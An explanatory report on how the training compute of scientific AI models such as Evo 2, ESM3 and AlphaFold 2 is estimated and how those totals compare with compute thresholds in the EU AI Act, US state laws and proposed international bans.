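# Training compute of scientific AI models compared with regulatory thresholds

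## What is training compute, and how is it estimated?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used this number to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a treaty draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations. These rules mainly target large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But scientists also train AI models on protein sequences, genomes and weather records, and an operation counts the same whether the data are English sentences or DNA. Whether a limit would cover a scientific model depends on how many operations its training took, which outsiders often have to estimate.

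Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Models of text and of biological sequences process their examples in units called tokens, such as a piece of a word, an amino acid in a protein or a single letter of DNA.

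A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is four orders of magnitude more than 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 at top speed would take about a hundred years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

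### Why regulators count operations

The argument for using training compute as a threshold starts from scaling laws. Researchers who trained the same kind of model at many sizes found that its prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, and that its abilities tend to improve as the error falls. More able models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test, and that the company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. They also argue that because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small developers. They still call compute a crude proxy, good enough as a first filter to select models for closer testing, and advise against using it alone to decide what a developer must do.

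Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is much more sceptical and describes the link between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". One piece of evidence is that Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for smaller size, and some techniques improve a model's results by using more compute when it is run, which training compute doesn't include. The size comparison is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model can still use a lot of it. But the broader point holds that the same number of training FLOP produces a more capable model each year.

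A scaling law describes one family of models on one kind of data. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports a scaling curve for the protein model ESM3, which got steadily better at predicting hidden parts of proteins as its size increased from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. That curve doesn't show what the same compute would achieve on text. Heim and Koessler make their case only for general-purpose models, and a matching FLOP count isn't enough to extend it to a protein model.

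### Counting from parameters and tokens

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. One needs only the size of the model and the amount of data it read:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train the network on one token. In the forward pass, which runs the token through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works back through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this takes two calculations per layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs to know to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much computation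 as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. Updating the parameters adds very little computation per token because it happens only once per batch, and a batch for the largest ESM3 model held about 4.2 million tokens.

Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, makes a convenient example. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give its size as 40.3 billion parameters and its training data as 9.3 trillion tokens:

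6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Their paper gives the same figure and notes that it ignores sequence length. Most language models contain attention layers, which compare the tokens in a passage with one another, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the passage. The factor of 6 leaves out this computation, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training involved very long texts. Evo 2 was trained on 7.7 trillion of its tokens in sequences of at most 8,192, which leaves about 1.6 trillion for later stages that lengthened the sequences to as much as a million. Its true total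 is therefore probably somewhat above 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, but it is hard to say by how much because Evo 2 combines attention with other kinds of layer that handle long sequences more efficiently.

Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so their training compute is calculated from the active parameters. The language model DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the active count gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full count would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high and well over the European threshold.

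### Counting from chips and hours

The other method ignores the design of the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

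This method suits AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that they trained it on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chip, for about a week at first and then for about four more days of fine-tuning. Each core has a peak speed of roughly 6.15 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and eleven days contain 950,400 seconds. At full speed the cores would have performed 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The paper's main text gives no utilisation, so an outsider has to assume one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, suggests 40% for networks other than large language models:

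128 × (6.15 × 10^13) × 950,400 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^21 FLOP

The total would be 1.5 × 10^21 if utilisation was 20% and 4.5 × 10^21 if it was 60%. Every value in this threefold range is hundreds of times smaller than the figure for Evo 2.

People who estimate training compute disagree about which method to prefer, mostly because they have different information. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database, favours counting operations where a paper gives enough detail, since the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. A developer knows its own utilisation and can report chips and hours without revealing its model's design or the size of its dataset. Hardware records also include the compute used by unusual training procedures, which a formula would miss.

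### Why the first formula fails for AlphaFold

The factor of 6 assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. This is approximately true for language models and for protein and DNA models of the same type, such as ESM3 and Evo 2. Many other scientific models use the same parameters repeatedly within a single example.

In an image network, a layer with 2,000 parameters might slide across a picture and do its calculation at 40,000 positions. Its forward pass would take about 160 million FLOP, but doubling the number of parameters gives an estimate of only 4,000. Epoch AI's more careful rule is to double the number of connections instead. The two estimates agree when each parameter serves one connection, but the parameter-based estimate is too low when many connections share a parameter.

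AlphaFold 2 reuses its parameters many times. During the main part of training, it processed stretches of 256 amino acids, each with a table of 65,536 entries, one for every pair. The network has 48 successive blocks, each of which applies its parameters across the whole table. Some steps update a pair using each amino acid in the stretch as the third corner of a triangle, which makes almost 17 million combinations. The network also feeds its output back in as input and runs through the same blocks again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

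The simple formula badly underestimates AlphaFold 2's training compute. The model has around 93 million parameters and saw about 10 million stretches of protein in its main training, or 2.6 billion amino acids. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of amino acids, and then by six, gives roughly 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about two thousand times less than the estimate from hardware.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to the training compute of graph networks, which several weather and materials models use. These networks represent their subject as points, such as places on a globe or atoms in a crystal, joined by lines. They apply the same small set of parameters at every point and along every line, so the compute depends on how many points and lines there are. Estimating it requires either adding up the operations layer by layer or working from the number of chips used and how long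 they ran.

### Where estimates go wrong

Even when the formula fits, it is easy to put the wrong number into it. ESM3 is the best example among scientific models. Its developers describe a training set of 771 billion unique tokens, and with 98 billion parameters that gives

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The ESM3 paper reports 1.07 × 10^24, more than twice as much, because the lower figure counts only unique tokens and the model processed many of them more than once. According to Hayes and colleagues, training ran for 430,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, so the model processed roughly 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and each unique token 2.3 times on average. Proteins from small groups came up more often because, according to the paper's supplement, the training program first picked a group of similar proteins at random and then a random protein within it. With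 1.8 trillion tokens and the exact size of 98.5 billion parameters, the formula gives the paper's figure of 1.07 × 10^24.

The formula also comes within about 3% of the totals that the paper reports for its smaller training runs. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the developers probably used the formula themselves, in which case their figures omit whatever it omits. The comparison table in Brixi and colleagues could still mislead other readers, since it lists 771 billion tokens for ESM3 beside 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two numbers are inconsistent unless one knows that tokens were repeated during training.

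Other mistakes come from units. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which some authors count as one operation and others, including Epoch AI, count as two. A TPU v3 chip contains two cores, so reading AlphaFold's 128 cores as 128 chips would double the estimate. Chips also run faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, and papers don't always specify which format the developers used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which trained for a week on a single chip. Without the number format, the estimate of its training compute could be off by a factor of four.

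An estimate also depends on which computation is counted as part of training the model. Jumper and colleagues trained one version of their network, used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 protein sequences, and then trained the network again from scratch with those predictions among its data. The estimate of 3 × 10^21 covers one training run, and including the earlier network would raise it, perhaps to about double. Fine-tuning a finished model usually adds around 1% to the total, according to Heim and Koessler, though it can improve a language model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Laws differ on which of these a developer has to count.

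Many scientific models have no compute estimate. When Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute in biology models, it had figures for only 163 of the 361 models in its dataset. It thinks it is unlikely to have missed any model far above the trend, because models that use a lot of compute tend to attract attention.

### How large the error is, and when it matters

When a developer publishes both the size of a language-style model and the number of tokens it processed, the formula's estimate should be within perhaps 10% or 20% of the true value, unless the model spent much of its training on very long sequences. Estimates based on guesses are less accurate. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where the researchers had to fill in some details. Epoch AI is more cautious. It gives its estimates ranges that should contain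 the true value nine times out of ten: a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A factor of three is a sensible default for a scientific model with a reasonably detailed paper.

Errors of this size can change a model's classification only if its training compute is close to a threshold. ESM3, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is 7% above the threshold in the treaty draft. The mistaken calculation from unique tokens would put it at less than half the threshold, and EvolutionaryScale, which built the model, rounds the figure on its website to 10^24, exactly the threshold. A regulator would need an agreed method of counting compute, and probably the allowed margin of error that Erben and colleagues suggest, before it could say whether ESM3 exceeds the threshold.

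Evo 2 has a wider margin. Its estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the model to fall below 10^24 FLOP. The estimate is also known to omit the compute needed for long sequences, which would raise the total. Even if the estimate for AlphaFold 2 were too low by a factor of 31, the true total would be about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the treaty draft's limit.

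## Which compute thresholds exist or have been proposed?

Governments and campaigners have set or proposed a threshold at every power of ten from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP. The laws in force require developers to disclose information or manage risks but allow training to go ahead. Bans have only been proposed, by people who want an international agreement to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for such an agreement and finds compute figures in four. The strictest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep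 the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

| Threshold (FLOP) | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | All AI |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Ban on post-training | All AI |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | In use, not binding | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | General-purpose models |
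| 10^23 | US Executive Order 14110, biology rule | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government | Models trained primarily on biological sequences |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Ban on training | All AI, with possible exemptions |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | General-purpose models |
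| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | Ban | Frontier AI, identified by compute |
| 10^25 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposals | Licence | Frontier AI, identified by compute |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public safety disclosures, incident reports | General-purpose models |
| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | General-purpose models |
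| 10^26 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026; figure from the draft decree | Risk assessment and management | AI systems generally |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110, general rule | Revoked January 2025 | Report to the government | All AI |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Proposals | Ban | Frontier AI, identified by compute |

### The European Union's two thresholds

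The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks well. Developers would find that hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text prompt. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

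The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP figure from a passage in the Act's preamble that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. It estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 FLOP in its original sample came from universities and non-profit groups, and it didn't consider those models representative of the ones the law was meant to regulate.

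For scientific models, the requirement to generate language, images or video matters more than the compute threshold. The Commission gives the example of a model of weather patterns or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative threshold. It isn't a general-purpose model because it can't produce text, speech, images or video from a prompt.

The guidelines contain no example of a protein or DNA model. These are slightly harder to classify because their output is a string of letters. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A string of DNA letters can't be used this way, so a pure DNA model should fall outside the definition. A biology model that also answered questions in English would meet the test, but its developer could still argue that it was competent at only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission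 uses that reasoning to exclude a 10^24 FLOP model that only transcribes speech. The Act also excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development.

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model above it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can contest the presumption by showing that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but not by citing safety measures it has added. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30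 in 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

Both figures can change. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Enforcement with fines began on 2 August 2026, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

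### Modifying someone else's model in the EU

Many scientists adapt an existing language model instead of training their own. In the EU, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that threshold would be roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times Evo 2's estimated training compute. A laboratory that fine-tunes a language model on chemistry papers will use far less.

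The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for people who modify large models. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. A modifier who crosses the limit mostly has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the heavier duties apply too.

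### American laws at 10^26

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which AGORA's copy of the act (2025) defines as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A weather model of any size would not meet this definition. A DNA model trained on genomes from every branch of life might have a "broad" dataset, but its developer could reasonably deny that it was designed for general output.

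A developer doesn't need the state's permission to cross the threshold, but it must publish a report on the model's uses and restrictions when it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might eventually need a separate law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

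New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and, in the New York State Senate's text, an identical definition of a foundation model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The act closely follows California's but differs in incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

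SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a wider scope because it did not require a model to be general. It would have covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. The cost test would have made little difference to the largest language models, but it would have exempted a scientific developer if better chips brought the cost of its training run down to $100 million or less.

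South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold to a government decree, and the draft decree put it at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of systems above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

### The American biology rule at 10^23

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first major use of a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites its general rule, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports covered training plans, the protection of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no threshold in force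 today is specific to biology.

This was the only rule in the table to treat a scientific field more strictly than everything else. The concern was that a specialised model trained with far less compute than a capable chatbot might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The order gave no calculation to support either number, and both were interim figures that the Secretary of Commerce could replace.

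The word "primarily" was a weak point. The order did not define it, so a developer could have measured the share of biological data in tokens, in examples or in compute. It was also unclear whether the three-dimensional structure of a protein counted as sequence data. More seriously, the test concerned the proportion of biological data in the training set instead of the amount. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DNA:

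6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is six times the biology threshold, so the developer would have had to report. If the developer had added 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the total would have risen to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but DNA would have made up less than 7% of the data. The general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have applied, and the developer would not have had to report, even though the model was trained on the same DNA.

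### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Under the MIRI draft agreement, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and a compute estimate in advance. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would prohibit training, though the body that administers it could authorise exceptions.

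The draft covers all kinds of AI, and its definition includes systems that learn from experience and improve their performance. Scher and colleagues concede that this definition may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban limited to today's language models might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence through other kinds of systems. Weather and protein models therefore fall within the draft's definition, though not within the EU's or California's.

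A separate ban covers post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to stop people from greatly improving powerful models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Anyone can download the parameters of many of them, so it is too late to prevent their use. But the draft defines post-training to include any training of a model created before the agreement took effect, so the ban would also cover scientific models. The developers of an existing DNA model could continue to train it only in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the original compute in the case of Evo 2.

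The EU's limit for modifiers is far looser than MIRI's. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 130 times higher, and modifiers who exceed it face paperwork and risk management requirements instead of a ban. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to a model's total training compute. For this model, that would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times what MIRI would allow.

### Why the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand

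The four proposals would prohibit training above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The limits differ partly because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They chose a low limit because they think one that is too high could lead to human extinction, while one that is too low would only sacrifice some benefits.

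Scher and colleagues based their 10^24 FLOP threshold on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban starts slightly below a level that had not proved catastrophic. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the great powers had to scrap ships they already owned.

The gap also allows for algorithmic progress, improvements in training methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the capability of today's 10^25 FLOP runs in about two years and today's 10^27 FLOP runs in a little over six. A fixed cap therefore becomes less protective over time. Progress can also come in jumps. According to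 the same research, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, alone produced a sevenfold saving.

In response, MIRI's draft would prohibit research on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, in addition to restricting training. It would also let officials lower the thresholds. The head of the technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Monitoring, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, would also help officials notice improvements that occur despite the ban. Scher and colleagues consider models of that size harmless so far. Training one would take about a week on 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

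A plan can set its ban higher if it has another safeguard at lower levels of compute. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator could refuse a licence or attach conditions over the two orders of magnitude below the outright ban at 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal as a ban at 10^25 with no lower tier.

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also limit how fast the hardware may run. Miotti and colleagues would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100 chips. At that speed, a developer trying to break the 10^27 FLOP ban would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would shorten this to about 116 days. They would require a licence starting at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s respectively, which gives the same times for reaching 10^25 FLOP.

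A ban with a lower compute threshold is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, unless its owner hides it. A facility with 100 of them fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and looks unremarkable from outside. At 40% utilisation, those 100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about ten months, but would need 800 years to perform 10^27. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's cap would therefore have to find much smaller facilities, which is why MIRI's draft also strictly limits unmonitored chips.

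Earlier proposals varied even more. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds for oversight or restriction as low as 10^21 FLOP, which Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested in 2023. Tolga Bilge proposed reserving training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibiting it above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Bilge later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which sets its ban at 10^27. None of these thresholds comes from a measured point at which AI becomes dangerous, and such large changes by the same people suggest that the numbers depend heavily on what they consider practical and on the other controls in the plan.

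### What counts towards the total

Two models trained on the same hardware for the same time could have different compute totals under different rules. The table compares the three instruments with the most detailed definitions.

| | EU AI Act, 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count | 16-bit equivalent or actual number of operations, whichever is higher |
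| Developer's own fine-tuning | Added to the total | Added to the total | Separate limit of 10^23 for each post-training run |
| Hyperparameter searches | Excluded if they only teach the developers something | No specific rule | Included if large-scale |
| Generating synthetic data | Included unless the data are public | No specific rule | No specific rule |

MIRI's proposal would count either the actual number of training operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to speed up training would therefore not lower a developer's count. Each operation on 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, would presumably count as two, which could penalise scientific models that need the extra precision. In the EU, the number format does not affect the count.

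Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the network or how strongly each error changes the parameters. To find good ones, developers often train many trial versions and discard most. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches like this. The Commission leaves out experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them, so a laboratory that trained a dozen small protein models to plan a large one would count only the large one.

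The EU and California count compute from later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so a model can cross their thresholds after its release. MIRI's Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run and contain no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could therefore split a large modification into several runs just below 10^23 FLOP, unless inspectors treated them as one run.

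For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which are training examples produced by a model. This includes discarded examples, so if a developer generates 100 and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But the Commission excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs teach another model. The AI Act's threshold doesn't apply to AlphaFold 2, which learned partly from an earlier network's predictions, but the Commission's method would exclude the compute used to train that earlier network, perhaps half of the total. The compute used to generate the predictions would count if they weren't public.

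For the 10^23 indicator, the Commission uses a narrower count, which includes only computation that directly updates the model's parameters and excludes computation used to generate synthetic data. A provider may use any estimation method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%, which is about four times the 7% by which ESM3 exceeds MIRI's threshold.

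## How much compute did AlphaFold, ESM3, Evo 2 and other biology models use?

Evo 2 had the largest known training run of any model built specifically for biology, at about 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP. ESM3, at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is the only other biology model with a published total above 10^24. AlphaFold 2, which won two of its developers a Nobel Prize, used around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 750 times less than Evo 2.

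Several of the other totals come from three sources. *ESMC-6B-hf* is the model page for a protein model from Biohub, a research organisation backed by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers xTrimoPGLM, a large Chinese protein model. Lin, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *HyPLM Technical Report*, compare the training compute of eight smaller protein models, including their own. In the table, "formula" and "hardware" are the two standard ways of estimating compute. The hardware estimates assume 40% utilisation.

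| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Method and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | Arc Institute and partners, 2025 | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.25 × 10^24 | Formula, Brixi and colleagues |
| ESM3 98B | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens, with repeats | 1.07 × 10^24 | Reported by Hayes and colleagues |
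| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University, 2023 | 100 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 | Formula, Epoch AI |
| ProGen3 46B | Profluent, 2025 | 46 billion, partly active | 1.5 trillion tokens | At most 4 × 10^23 | Formula with all parameters |
| ESMC-6B | EvolutionaryScale, now Biohub, 2024 | 6 billion | 2.5 billion clusters of similar proteins | 2.37 × 10^23 | Reported by Biohub |
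| ESMFold2 | Biohub, 2026 | 6 billion in its base model | ESMC-6B's data, plus structures | At least 2.37 × 10^23 with its base model | From the ESMC-6B total |
| ESM2-15B | Meta, 2022 | 15 billion | About 1 trillion tokens | About 9 × 10^22 | Formula, with the token count of a smaller ESM-2 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, 2024 | – | Structures of proteins and other molecules | 1 to 4 × 10^22 | Hardware, rough |
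| E1-600M | Profluent, 2025 | 641 million | 4 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^22 | Formula, Lin and colleagues |
| Evo 1 | Arc Institute and partners, 2024 | 7 billion | 300 billion DNA letters | 1.26 × 10^22 | Formula, Brixi and colleagues |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and Recursion, 2025 | – | Structures and binding measurements | About 5 × 10^21 | Hardware, rough |
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind, 2021 | 93 million | Structures, plus related sequences | 3 × 10^21 | Hardware, from Jumper and colleagues |
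| HyPLM-Flash | Tencent, 2026 | 652 million | 726 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10^21 | Formula, Lin and colleagues |

Placing a model in this table requires its size as well as its name, because developers often release several sizes under one name. The publicly downloadable version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, by Lin and colleagues' count. The 98-billion-parameter version, which EvolutionaryScale kept closed, took over 400 times as much. The smaller Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

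### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Protein language models such as ESM2, ESMC and xTrimoPGLM learn from amino acid sequences alone. In the most common training method, the model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. ESM3 applies the same method to information about a protein's shape and function as well as its sequence.

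To guess hidden amino acids, a model must learn a good deal of biology. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how these models come to group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they repel water, without being given either property. The probability that a model assigns to a mutated protein also correlates with laboratory measurements of the mutation's effect. Researchers therefore use the models to screen mutations, improve antibodies and design new proteins.

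Evo 2 does something similar with DNA, predicting the next letter. Its training data include genomes from bacteria, archaea, plants, animals and other organisms. Brixi and colleagues used it to judge which changes to the human gene BRCA1 are likely to stop the gene working and so raise the risk of breast cancer. Given part of the human mitochondrial genome, it also wrote new sequences of about 16,000 letters with the expected numbers of genes. The published version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), adds experiments confirming that its designs control which stretches of DNA are open to the cell's machinery.

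Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi from its training data. In their tests, the proteins it generated for human viruses were effectively random. Including those viruses would barely have changed its training compute, so the compute total doesn't indicate whether the model has this particular dangerous ability.

AlphaFold 2 relies on related proteins from other species to predict a protein's shape. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold 3 can also predict the shapes that proteins form with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) found that the model was far more accurate than standard software at predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein.

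The main text of the AlphaFold 3 paper gives no chip count or training time. Engineers who work on faster training for this kind of model cite a run of 11 days on 128 chips. If those were A100s at 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. With so little information, this estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, so the total could be just over 4 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaFold 3 also uses a lot of compute after training, which doesn't count as training compute. For example, its predictions of how antibodies attach to their targets kept improving as Abramson and colleagues ran the model up to 1,000 times for each one and picked the best result.

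### Why language models take so much more

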